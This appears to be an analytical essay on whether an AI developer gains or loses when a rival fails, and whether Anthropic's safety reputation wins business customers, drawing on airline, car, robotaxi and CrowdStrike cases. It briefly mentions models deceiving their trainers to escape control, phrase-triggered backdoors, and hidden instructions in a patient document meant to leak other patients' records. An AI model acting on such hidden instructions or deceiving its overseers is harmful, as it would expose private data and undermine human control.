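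The cause of an accident is often unclear. Savage points out that air crashes tend to follow from a bizarre set of circumstances, so passengers cannot easily tell whether to blame the airline, the weather or bad luck. Competitors may not know whether they have the same weakness. Fang, Astvansh and colleagues (2024) describe how General Motors offered incentives to car buyers after Toyota recalled vehicles over faulty accelerator pedals. Some of the General Motors brands that advertised heavily at the time used the same pedal. An AI developer that advertises against a rival after a security failure runs a similar risk, since a method of bypassing one model's safeguards may also work on others.

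After Volkswagen was caught cheating on diesel emissions tests, buyers also turned away from other German cars, even though the fraud seemed specific to Volkswagen, whose employees had chosen to cheat. The buyers' suspicion had some basis. In 2020, Daimler, which made Mercedes-Benz cars, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle US allegations that it had also used software to cheat on the tests. When outsiders cannot inspect a product, a scandal at one company is evidence about the others. *Financial Misrepresentation and Its Impact on Rivals* likewise found that accusations of fraud did more damage to rivals whose own affairs were opaque. AI developers are in a similar position because buyers can seldom check how safe their products are.

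Driverless taxis are a closer case to AI. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report about the accident to federal investigators. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

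Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company and Cruise's main competitor in San Francisco, kept its permits. In March 2024, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed it to expand to Los Angeles despite objections from local officials. By August, Waymo was providing more than 100,000 paid rides a week, twice as many as in May.

The accident could easily have counted against every driverless car, since a human driver would probably have realized that someone was under the vehicle. But Cruise's failure to be honest about the accident set it apart, and that failure was not evidence against Waymo's technology. California also issued permits to each company separately, so officials could take Cruise's cars off the road without stopping Waymo. If an AI regulator could restrict one developer's models and leave the others on sale, the competitive effect would likewise be larger.

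Waymo's growth is weak evidence that it profited from Cruise's accident. The company was already expanding in several cities, and nobody can observe how many people would have used driverless taxis without the accident. Waymo may have gained a larger share of a market that grew more slowly than it otherwise would have.

### How easily customers can switch

Competitors can win a company's customers only if those customers can switch to them. In *Industry structure and ripple effects of bankruptcy announcements*, Cheng and McDonald compared airline and railroad bankruptcies. The surviving airlines' shares had positive abnormal returns, while the surviving railroads' shares had negative ones. They attribute the difference to market structure. A likely reason is that two airlines often fly the same route, whereas a railroad's customer may have no other line nearby.

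Having few competitors often helps the survivors, but it does not necessarily mean that customers can switch easily. *Financial Misrepresentation and Its Impact on Rivals* found that companies in less competitive industries gained when a rival's misrepresentation was exposed, while those in more competitive industries lost. *Industry contagion in loan spreads* gives one reason, citing evidence from Lang and Stulz that when a company goes bankrupt in an industry with few companies, the survivors can gain market share and more power over prices. Railroads show that having few competitors is not enough if the survivors do not serve the same customers. The market for leading AI models has few suppliers, and their products are mostly substitutes for one another, so gains should be more likely.

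Customers who could switch may still decide to stay, as happened after the CrowdStrike outage. On July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Costa, Cró and colleagues (2025), in *Airline stock market reaction to CrowdStrike IT outage*, examined the effect on 76 listed airlines, many of which depended on CrowdStrike's software. More than 42,000 flights ran late on the first day. The airlines' shares suffered significant losses, but only in the two days before and after the event, and airlines with better cyber-risk ratings were more resilient. Costa and colleagues also cite an event study that found losses across the information technology industry, which recovered within a week.

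CrowdStrike's direct competitors did better than the technology industry as a whole. On the day of the outage, CrowdStrike's shares fell about 11%, while its rival SentinelOne's rose about 8%. These price changes are not adjusted as they would be in an event study, but they match the pattern Naumovska and Lavie found in software, in which close competitors gained and more distant companies lost.

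CrowdStrike's competitors gained fewer customers than their share prices implied. Changing security software on thousands of computers is slow and risky, and CrowdStrike offered its customers generous terms to stay. In the quarter that ended in October 2024, after its outage had stopped airlines around the world, it still retained about 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers.

CrowdStrike's competitors tried to exploit the outage. SentinelOne's chief executive, Tomer Weingarten, blamed CrowdStrike's design decisions. Michael Sentonas, CrowdStrike's president, complained to the Financial Times about rivals that used the outage to frighten customers and promote their own products. He also said that no security company could guarantee it would never cause a similar incident.

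Each side had a commercial interest in its explanation. Customers have less reason to leave a company after a failure if they think it could have happened to any company, whereas a competitor benefits if they think the cause was specific to the company that failed. Neither source is reliable, and customers who cannot examine the software have to decide which to believe. After an AI accident, the developer responsible would probably say that the whole field has yet to solve the problem. A rival that markets itself on safety would have to dispute this without being certain that its own models were immune.

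In response to the outage, Microsoft also began altering Windows so that security products could run outside the core of the operating system, because a faulty update inside the core can crash the whole computer. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant new engineering work for CrowdStrike's competitors, which had not caused the problem.

### Why share prices are an imperfect guide to AI developers

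Event studies have useful lessons for AI developers, but the method would be hard to apply to them directly. Anthropic's shares began trading only in November 2026. Brown and colleagues required at least 200 days of share prices before an accident, and Anthropic will not have that many until the second half of 2027. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose share price depends heavily on advertising. Alphabet also owns part of Anthropic, so an accident at Anthropic could damage one of Alphabet's investments while helping its own AI business, and the change in its share price would show only the combined effect.

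Adjusting for general market movements creates another problem. Companies that sell or depend on AI now account for a large part of the main US share indexes. If an AI disaster lowered the whole market by 5%, an event study would subtract that fall as if it were unrelated to the disaster. A developer whose shares also fell by 5% might then show no abnormal return, even though contagion had caused the entire loss. This error would be larger for more severe disasters.

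Investors can also misjudge what customers will do. The less sophisticated investors in Naumovska and Lavie's study sold shares in companies that were about to benefit, and chemical shares recovered within weeks of Bhopal. Two years after the disaster, the US Congress passed a law requiring companies to report the hazardous chemicals they stored. Investors may have expected such a law, but a 20-day study cannot show whether they estimated its cost correctly.

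Studies of sales avoid some of these problems. They also found more damage to competitors than most of the share-price studies did. Traffic fell 5% for other Taiwanese airlines, and sales fell 34.6% for other German carmakers. Sales and share prices measure different things, so these percentages are not directly comparable with those from the share-price studies. A developer that wanted to know whether a rival's accident had helped it would still learn more from its own contracts than from its share price.

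### Advice that conflicts with a safety brand

The car and software studies lead to contradictory advice about how a company should respond when a rival fails. Borah told the University of Washington that a carmaker affected by a domestic rival's recall should keep quiet, wait for the trouble to pass, and try to differentiate itself before the next recall. Borah and Tellis also advise the recalling company against advertising an apology, because the ads draw attention to the problem and harm rivals too.

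Naumovska and Lavie advise close competitors of a disgraced company to emphasize detailed similarities between their products and that company's, so that investors recognize who is likely to win its customers. They advise companies that do not compete directly with it to emphasize broad differences. Anthropic's models compete directly with OpenAI's, so the first recommendation would apply to Anthropic if OpenAI were disgraced, but Anthropic has built its public identity on being different from OpenAI.

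The conflict is partly one of wording, because a developer can tell customers both that its model will do the same work as the failed rival's and that it takes more care in training and testing. Chrysler benefited from a similar combination without having to explain it, because car buyers already knew which companies were Japanese and which were American. Customers have more trouble telling which AI developers are careful.

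Competitors also find it harder to claim that their product is both equivalent and safer when the accident comes from the technology itself. After a leaked password, a competitor can make both claims, and customers can at least partly check them. After a model has behaved dangerously in a way its developer did not expect, customers may ask a competitor that stresses how similar its own model is whether it would behave the same way. If the competitor stresses the differences instead, it must show that they would have prevented the accident, and customers considering a switch will want that evidence within days.

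## Does a reputation for safety win business customers?

Anthropic sells safety to companies mainly as a way to avoid everyday business problems. Its information sheet *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI*, from the time of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, tells prospective customers that Anthropic's safety measures mean "fewer PR crises, less downtime, and lower chances of regulatory fines".

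Much of the research behind that claim concerns larger dangers. For example, Anthropic's researchers study whether a model could deceive the people who train it, which might one day help it escape their control. The sheet recasts this danger as an AI system that withholds critical information from a company's managers. It describes a model that behaves normally until it receives a particular phrase as a data breach risk. It presents the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, as a source of ethical guidelines for the customer's own AI strategy.

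The sheet also quotes satisfied customers. A manager at GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, praised Claude for avoiding unsafe or deceptive behavior and for writing accurate code. An executive at nCino, which makes software for banks, recalled that one of nCino's first questions to AI suppliers was about their trust and security policies, and that Anthropic seemed to be ahead. The executive added that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance had "blown our minds". Both customers mentioned safety and performance together, but Anthropic picked them, so their praise mostly shows what Anthropic thinks will persuade others.

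### What businesses mean by trust

Suppose a hospital wants an AI model to summarize patients' notes. The hospital needs to know who can read the notes, how long the developer keeps them, and whether the arrangement complies with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The summaries have to be accurate, and the service has to be running when doctors need it. The model must also resist manipulation, because a document sent in by a patient could contain hidden instructions to reveal other patients' records. The hospital's lawyers will want the contract to settle who pays if any of this goes wrong.

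Contract terms can be very detailed. Many businesses ask for *zero data retention*, a promise that the developer will delete their prompts and the model's answers as soon as it has processed them. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the promise covers only some of the company's products. Claude for Excel is not eligible, outside software that a customer connects to Claude has its own rules, and Anthropic keeps some flagged content even from customers with zero data retention.

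Almost everything on the hospital's list concerns product safety, although resistance to manipulation also gives the public some protection. The list gives the hospital no reason to ask whether the developer would delay a dangerous model or how well it guards its most capable systems against theft.

### A safety rule that customers resisted

In 2026, one of Anthropic's precautions against catastrophic misuse made its product worse by the standards of many business customers. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, from June 9 the company kept all prompts to its most capable models, known as the Mythos class, and all their answers for 30 days. Customers could no longer have zero data retention with these models.

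The rule had a plausible safety purpose. Someone planning a cyberattack can divide the work into many requests that each look harmless, and a developer that deletes every request immediately may never see the pattern. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the same problem. But the rule burdened the businesses whose data Anthropic kept and mostly benefited other people.

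OpenAI saw an opportunity in Anthropic's data retention requirement. On August 19 it promised business customers that it would keep offering zero data retention with its best models, and it previewed a system for detecting misuse across many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) explains that the system would send OpenAI a narrowly defined warning signal. Anthropic dropped its requirement less than three months after introducing it. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes the reversal to pressure from businesses.

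As an alternative to its 30-day data retention rule, Anthropic created a program that lets customers keep the data themselves, on their own servers or with approved cloud providers. Until the program was ready, eligible businesses could use the Fable models, which belong to the Mythos class, without Anthropic keeping any data. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers could store their own prompts and answers by November 23. The 30-day rule remains the default for the newest of these models, and a business needs Anthropic's express permission to avoid it.

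Competition pushed both companies to look for ways to detect misuse without reading customers' data. If these methods work, businesses and the public will both benefit. But for some weeks, Anthropic had given up a safeguard for certain customers and did not yet have a replacement.

The episode is also evidence of what businesses will give up to help prevent catastrophes. Anthropic did not charge extra for the safeguard, but many customers still objected. This suggests that Anthropic's reputation was not enough to persuade them to trust it with their data for 30 days. It does not prove that they care little about cyberattacks on strangers, because some may have been legally forbidden to leave records with a supplier, as banks and hospitals can be.

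Other companies want more control than either developer offers. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that some are turning to open models, which they can download and run on their own computers. This protects a company's secrets very well, but it also prevents the developer from seeing how anyone uses the model. A strong demand for product safety can therefore lead buyers to a product with weaker protection against catastrophic misuse.

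### What Anthropic tells investors about its reputation

Anthropic published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, 2026. On the cover, the company describes itself as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the section on risks to the business is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus.

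Anthropic says in its prospectus that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract enterprises, but warns that a safety lapse could do it disproportionate damage. Customers who chose a company for its safety have the most reason to leave after a lapse. Suppose two developers each earn 30 and have identical accidents, after which a tenth of ordinary customers leave. The first has only ordinary customers and loses 3. The second earns 10 of its 30 from customers who chose it for safety, and three in ten of those leave, so it loses 3 from them and 2 from the rest, or 5 in all. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* also says that safety is central to Anthropic's brand and that a failure could damage businesses' trust.

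Anthropic also warns that its precautions could slow it down relative to competitors. If so, maintaining its reputation for safety carries an ongoing cost as well as a risk, and the company needs extra sales or higher prices to cover that cost.

In the prospectus, Anthropic warns that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" (AI that is among the most capable) could harm its business even if its own models were not responsible (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It expects the harm to come through damage to the industry's reputation, a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses".

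These are the two losses in the formula for a rival's accident, lower demand (*h*) and the cost of new rules (*C*). Anthropic writes "any frontier AI", and so accepts that a competitor's failure might hurt it despite its years of presenting itself as different. The warning covers only significant incidents, and Anthropic does not estimate their likelihood or cost.

Companies use this part of a prospectus for bad news, so Anthropic may expect to gain customers from the failed rival even though it doesn't mention this in the passage. Companies also write this part to limit their legal liability, because investors who lose money can sue if the prospectus left out a serious risk. An extra warning has almost no downside, so lawyers include nearly everything that could plausibly go wrong. The passage is therefore good evidence that Anthropic recognizes shared fate, but little indication of how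 much the company worries about it.

The website The State of AI sees more significance in the legal setting. It argues that talk of existential risk used to have few consequences for Anthropic and helped distinguish it from rivals, whereas a company can be held legally liable for what it tells investors. This is a fair point about sincerity, since Anthropic would be unwise to describe a risk it thought imaginary. But liability gives it no reason to rank its risks by importance.

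Two critics think Anthropic left too much out of its prospectus, despite the length of its warnings. Mowshowitz believes the company played down both the danger from AI and its own willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to look as normal as possible. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus contains little about the risks to anyone other than investors. A prospectus exists to inform shareholders, so harm to the public appears in it mainly where it could reduce Anthropic's earnings.

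Refusing business on principle can also lose a company other customers. In its S-1 filing, Anthropic warned that its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude could lead customers to delay purchases, cancel them or demand stronger contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

### How many businesses buy from Anthropic

Anthropic has won business customers, whether or not its reputation for safety is the reason. Ramp, a payments company, publishes a monthly index of AI adoption based on what American businesses pay for through its cards and bill-payment service. The index covers more than 85,000 businesses and counts one as an adopter if it paid for an AI product during the month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). In April 2026, 34.4% of businesses in the index paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI, according to a Chinese analysis of the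 two companies' rivalry (光锥智能, 2026, *把OpenAI按在地上摩擦，Anthropic怎么做到的？*). By October the figures were 44.8% and 40.6% (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

Many of these businesses pay both companies. Kharazian, Ramp's economist, puts the share that paid any AI company in October at 56.8%. Anthropic's 44.8% and OpenAI's 40.6% add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of all businesses in the index must have paid both. That minimum is nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's customers. These shared customers had not rejected OpenAI as unsafe. They could also move work quickly from one company to the other without approving a new supplier, so an accident at either would have a larger competitive effect.

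Ramp's customers are not typical of all businesses. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, a Ukrainian account of Ramp's data, notes that they lean toward technology companies and that the index misses large corporations that manage their spending through other providers. Large corporations matter a great deal to Anthropic. About 250 customers each brought in more than $10 million over the previous year, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. A corporation that spends that much can have its own staff test a model, so it has less need to rely on a supplier's reputation.

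The annual report on business spending from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, *2026* (2026), shows a larger lead for Anthropic. Anthropic's share of what companies pay to connect AI models to their own software rose from 40% to 55% in a year, while OpenAI's rose from 27% to 31% and Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Menlo owns part of Anthropic, so it benefits if people think Anthropic is winning. But it explains the spending by saying that, for now, "money follows capability". As an investor, Menlo might have been expected to credit Anthropic's reputation for safety if it had seen customers paying for it.

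Other business surveys focus more on whether AI is useful than on how companies choose a supplier. Benaich cites a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, in which nearly nine in ten said their organization regularly used AI for at least one business function. Axios cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% of which had cut costs by less than 10% with AI. Neither result shows whether safety affected anyone's choice of developer.

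Most of Anthropic's growth appears, from its own figures, to have come from customers it already had. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900%, so existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.38 billion. If the retention figure applied to all of that revenue, the same customers would have spent about $12.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 73% of the total. The true share depends on which customers and periods Anthropic counts, but it is probably large. Safety may have helped to win those customers, but by 2026 they had used Claude for at least a year and could judge much of its reliability for themselves.

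### Coding ability and price

Businesses buy AI mainly to write software. Kharazian found that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Menlo estimates that AI developers' own coding products grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. Anthropic entered this market early with Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits programs with little supervision.

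The timing also favors coding as the main explanation. Anthropic had presented itself as the careful developer since 2021, but it did not pass OpenAI in business customers until the spring of 2026. According to 光锥智能, annualized revenue from Claude Code doubled in about a month to more than $2.5 billion in February, and Anthropic's share of businesses in Ramp's index began to rise faster at about the same time. Menlo reports an even quicker change on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to hundreds of models. Traffic from AI agents there tripled in the week after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which is faster than reputations usually change.

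SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, is growing in a similar way. Its share of businesses in Ramp's index rose by 2.2 percentage points in October, to 6.3%, while Anthropic's rose by 1.1 points. Kharazian compares SpaceXAI's path to Anthropic's and attributes SpaceXAI's rise to a strong coding product and a popular agent. If that is right, a company can win business customers quickly without first building a reputation for safety, although SpaceXAI is still far behind the leaders.

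Price also matters. In June, Matt Rogers, the head of the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" for AI developers. Kharazian reports that the average price of a million tokens, the small pieces of text that developers charge for, fell by 21% in one month. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic has been strict about discounts once customers use up the tokens they have paid for, which gave OpenAI a chance to win business by being more flexible.

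A firm can refuse discounts only if its customers value something they cannot easily get elsewhere. Anthropic's customers could value safety, Claude's coding, or both, and a refusal to discount doesn't show which. Anthropic's prices have also fallen along with the rest of the market's. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

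### Why new models bring in most of the money

Models released in the previous six months brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or at least $13.5 billion of $17.0 billion. Customers apparently care a great deal about having the latest model, which fits the view that capability drives sales.

The figure is weaker evidence against a safety brand than it first appears, because most of these customers may have upgraded from an older Claude model to a newer one. That would show they preferred the new model to the old one, but not how close they came to choosing a rival. A reputation for safety could still have kept them from looking elsewhere.

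New models might even make a good reputation more useful. A business that adopts a model the week it is released has no experience of how that model behaves, and few outsiders have had time to test it. The business can only go by the developer's earlier record. A buyer who replaces a model every few months is in this position each time.

The high share from new models makes delay expensive. If a safety test delayed a release by a month, customers would keep using the previous model, so Anthropic would not lose all the revenue it expected from the new one. But most of those customers also pay OpenAI, and they could try its latest model while they waited. A developer that markets itself on safety has to hope buyers will see such a delay as a sign of care.

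### Anthropic's slower third quarter

Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. That is still fast growth, but the slowdown is some evidence of what customers respond to. The company also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, but this had little to do with customers' opinions. It happened mainly because the company rented computing power at short notice and recorded charges for a program that matches employees' donations.

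Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth mostly to the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its competitors' models. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's Astra model was impressive. He also mentions the data-retention rule and the possibility that businesses use less AI in the summer. Kharazian, whom Сизов quotes, had similarly said in August that developers were increasingly choosing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Fable 5 had disappointed because of its price and retention requirements.

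Lower prices directly explain only a little of the change. Without the $600 million in reductions and discounts, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%, assuming customers had bought the same amount. The remaining explanations are harder to separate because they affected customers at the same time. The retention rule, a safety measure, was in force for most of the quarter, so it may have lost Anthropic sales and caused some of the slowdown.

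None of these observers blamed a loss of confidence in Anthropic's general commitment to safety. If its reputation stayed much the same from spring to autumn, that reputation cannot explain why growth was fast in one quarter and much slower in the next. It also did not stop customers from spending more with OpenAI when OpenAI's models improved. However, Anthropic kept its customers, with nearly 44% of the businesses in Ramp's index paying it in July and slightly more in October. This could be because its reputation helps to hold customers through a poor run of models, or equally because businesses keep a second subscription in case the next Claude is better.

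### Why sales figures cannot isolate the effect of safety

Anthropic's reputation for safety could have raised its sales throughout 2026 without affecting their ups and downs. Similarly, a shop on a busy street may have good and bad months because of its prices, even though it would sell half as much in any month on a quiet street. Measuring the reputation's effect directly would require comparing Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that had the same models and prices but no reputation for safety.

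Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI is a poor way to measure the effect of a reputation for safety, because the companies differ in too many other ways. Even within one model, safety and capability are hard to separate. A model that follows instructions carefully and seldom invents facts is both safer for the customer and better at writing software. A manager who buys it for its coding ability may cite safety when asked, because that sounds responsible. Another company may choose Claude because its lawyers feel comfortable with the supplier, and its engineers may later explain the choice by pointing to test scores.

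An experiment on willingness to pay could separate the two. Researchers might ask purchasing managers to choose between pairs of imaginary models that vary independently in coding ability, price, data handling and the results of an outside safety audit. If managers were equally happy with an unaudited model at $10 per million tokens and an otherwise identical audited one at $11, the audit would be worth 10% to them. But people tend to overstate what they would pay when the choice is hypothetical. A developer could learn more by giving its safety brochure to a random half of its prospective customers and comparing how many in each half signed contracts.

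Anthropic's reversal on data retention is close to an experiment, because it removed an obstacle for businesses that insist on zero retention and changed little for others. Anthropic could compare how much each group spent on Fable before and after. If the first group's spending rose by 30% and the second's by 10%, the difference of 20 percentage points would be a rough estimate of what the rule had cost in lost sales. This would measure how much businesses value control of their data, not what they would pay to protect the public from a catastrophe.

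Some buyers may also treat safety as a minimum requirement. The nCino executive's account suggests this, since questions about trust came before questions about performance. A bank might consider five AI suppliers, reject two because its security team distrusts them, and buy from whichever of the other three has the model that writes the best code. The bank would truthfully say in a survey that coding ability decided its choice, even though safety concerns had already ruled out two suppliers.

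If many businesses buy this way, a developer earns almost nothing extra in an ordinary year by being somewhat safer than an acceptable rival. Most of Anthropic's customers also pay OpenAI, so OpenAI evidently meets their standard. A serious failure could push OpenAI below that standard. Anthropic's reputation for safety would then become far more valuable, unless the failure also led the bank to reject every AI supplier.

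## Can a developer advertise safety without making all AI look dangerous?

A reputation for safety brings in business only if buyers have heard of it, so a developer that sells itself on safety has to talk about safety in public. Doing so may put buyers off by making AI in general look dangerous. Similarly, a butcher whose window sign promises that the meat will not poison anyone gives passers-by a reason to prefer that shop, but also gives most of them a new worry about meat.

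*What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) applies this argument to Anthropic. Engineers, investors and business buyers may take Amodei's warnings as a sign of diligence, but in Gioino's view the general public hears that AI is dangerous, including Claude. Reassurance doesn't help much, because it also reminds people of the danger.

Frightening advertising is more tempting because the advertiser's rivals bear much of the damage. Suppose again that the AI industry earns 100, of which developer B earns 30. B runs a frightening advertisement that wins it 2% of its rivals' business, or 1.4, and reduces demand for everyone's AI by 2%. B loses 0.6 from the fall in demand but gains 0.8 overall, while its rivals lose 2.8. B profits unless the advertisement reduces demand by more than about 4.7%. For a developer earning only 10 that also won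 2% of its rivals' business, the limit would be 18%. Such advertising therefore suits small challengers better than a developer like Anthropic, which is no longer small.

### The airlines' rule against mentioning danger

Early airlines had good reason not to remind people of crashes. In 1929, crashes killed 61 people in the United States. *Why safety isn't safe*, a Fly the Branded Skies blog post on airline marketing, equates that to about 7,000 deaths a year at today's passenger numbers. A marketing professor wrote in 1942 that, according to surveys, fear kept more people from flying than cost did.

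The historian Richard Popp studied how advertisers dealt with the fear of flying between the 1920s and the 1970s. Popp's *Commercial pacification* describes two theories behind their campaigns, that the fear was feminine and that it came from an underdeveloped mind. Gioino, citing Popp's research, writes that by the 1930s airlines followed unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work in their advertisements, because any of these might make a reader think of a crash.

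In late 1937, American Airlines came close to breaking the industry's taboo against advertising safety. It advertised a "Low-Level Airway" to California through southern sunshine. W. A. Patterson, the president of United Air Lines, thought American was hinting that its route was safer, and replied in newspaper ads that United's planes crossed fewer miles of mountains. Time magazine explained that the industry objected to this kind of argument because a customer who hears that one airline's route is needlessly risky may take a train instead of another airline. Patterson and American's president settled the matter over dinner, and Time expected American to go back to advertising speed, comfort and hostesses.

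The taboo therefore depended on competitors restraining one another, since any single airline might gain by breaking it. According to Fly the Branded Skies, some airlines did break it, openly advertising their safety records in the 1930s and 1940s. This is compatible with Popp's rules, because an airline could print a clean record and still keep mountains out of the picture, but the industry's silence was never as complete as Gioino suggests.

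Gioino's main warning is Pan Am's campaign in the 1980s. In 1986, when terrorist attacks were keeping Americans off international flights, the airline sought approval for a $5 security surcharge on transatlantic tickets (Los Angeles Times, *$5 on Transatlantic Flights*). It then advertised a new security program called Alert. An official at its competitor TWA denied that Pan Am was ahead on security but told the Detroit Free Press (1986), "It's not something you want to get into a public dispute about." In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The jury in *In re Air Disaster at Lockerbie Scotland on Dec. 21, 1988* found that Pan Am's wilful misconduct was a substantial factor in the disaster, and an appeals court called Alert "a misleading public relations ploy".

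Pan Am rejected similar allegations made in a television drama. Its spokesman said in The Holmes Report's *TV Docudrama Reopens Pan Am's Wounds* (1991) that the airline had spent far more on security than the surcharge raised. If the courts were right, though, Pan Am had promised more security than it provided, so the campaign is a poor test of whether honest safety advertising frightens customers. An accurate advertisement might not have done the same harm.

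Some airlines were still willing to compete on safety after Lockerbie, although Gioino also cites a security expert who said it persuaded the whole industry to give up the word "safe" for good. In 1991, American's chief executive said the airline was ready to compete on safety. A few years later, after a deadly crash at the discount carrier ValuJet, its competitor Kiwi advertised a "perfect safety record". Regulators eventually shut Kiwi down for safety violations.

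The Holmes Report's *Fear of Flying* (1989), an article in a public relations trade magazine, gives clearer reasons for the airlines' caution. It argues that repeated assurances make passengers wonder why they need assuring. Bill Jackman of the Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade group, told the magazine that after an accident, an airline that has talked about safety looks worse than one that kept quiet. American preferred to praise its pilots and mechanics. El Al, which had the strongest reputation for security, asked passengers to arrive two hours early and let them see its guards. Passengers could judge some of the effort for themselves without El Al having to mention bombs.

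The same article cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said flying had become less safe over the previous five years. Yet air travel showed no sign of becoming less popular. People may keep buying a product even when they tell pollsters it worries them.

### Why safety sold Volvos

Volvo, the Swedish carmaker that introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, has advertised safety for decades without discouraging people from buying cars. Drivers already know that cars crash, so they learn nothing new from an advertisement about crashes, and many have no convenient alternative to driving. Buyers can see a seat belt and look up crash test results, and most of the protection goes to their own families.

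Volvo's promise is also easier to keep than an airline's. Volvo has traditionally claimed that people are more likely to survive a crash in its cars, so a crash that the driver walks away from is good publicity. An airline that advertises safety is promising that its planes won't crash.

Product safety in AI is closer to Volvo's case. A hospital already worries about leaked records, its lawyers can read the contract, and it benefits if the protection works. Catastrophic safety is closer to the airlines' case, because a purchasing manager may never have thought about AI-assisted bioweapons until a developer brought them up, and one disaster would destroy the developer's claim to prevent disasters.

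Even Volvo, despite its success, sells only about 1% of the world's new cars. Safety can support a profitable niche, but Anthropic has a much larger share of its market and has planned its computing costs around that share.

### Anthropic's "hard questions"

Anthropic's 2026 television advertisement "There's hope in hard questions" opens on a burning house, then shows a crowd under facial recognition, a person sleeping on a city street and rows of tombstones. Voices ask whether AI can be trusted and who will "hit the brakes". According to Fast Company Middle East's *Advertising isn't the answer to Anthropic's hard questions*, the questions turn hopeful about halfway through, such as whether AI might make someone a better teacher or mother, or cure diseases.

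Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote of Anthropic's advertisement, "i thought this was satire". Landymore (2026) took the message to be the one in the headline, *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*. Others were kinder. TechRadar's *I thought it was satire* describes the reactions as mixed, though its headline says the advertisement was "getting widely blasted".

Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026) says that many people already have serious concerns about AI and that addressing them is the company's job. Anthropic had surveyed 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears, and it promised to report publicly on what it did in response to the questions people sent in. On this account, the advertisement repeated fears that the public already had.

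Critics say Anthropic exaggerates the danger of AI so that buyers will value a careful supplier and believe its models are extremely powerful. An Instagram user quoted by Fast Company Middle East wrote that the "gloom and doom" in the first half of the advertisement is Claude's business model. Anthropic does benefit when people think of it as the company that takes the risks seriously. But the advertisement would be an odd way to exploit fear, because its questions give viewers no reason to think that Claude is safer than ChatGPT.

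Executives' statements ahead of Anthropic's planned share offering also fit the theory poorly. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei, who had predicted enormous losses of white-collar jobs, later toned the warning down, and that Altman changed his message in a similar way as both companies prepared to sell shares. If fear had been good for business, the two executives would have had little reason to soften their warnings just then. But critics can fairly say the change shows how much commercial needs influence what executives tell the public about risk.

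Anthropic had much more success with its Super Bowl advertising in February, which mocked OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. The marketing professor Scott Galloway told Fortune (2026) that people who confide in a chatbot about depression would lose trust in it if it tried to sell them something. The campaign won the top film prize at the Cannes Lions, the advertising industry's main awards, but the prizes reflect the opinions of advertising professionals, not sales.

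The February campaign criticized a decision by one company, OpenAI, and Anthropic promised that Claude would carry no advertisements. Anyone who used Claude could check that promise. The criticism didn't suggest that AI itself was dangerous, so Anthropic could make it without giving its own customers a reason to leave.

### What the polls found

Gioino cites opinion polls alongside the argument that Amodei's warnings may be turning people against AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) and the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) all report that Americans grew more worried in 2026, but the size of the increase differs greatly between them.

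| Pollster | Opinion | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% | 39% |
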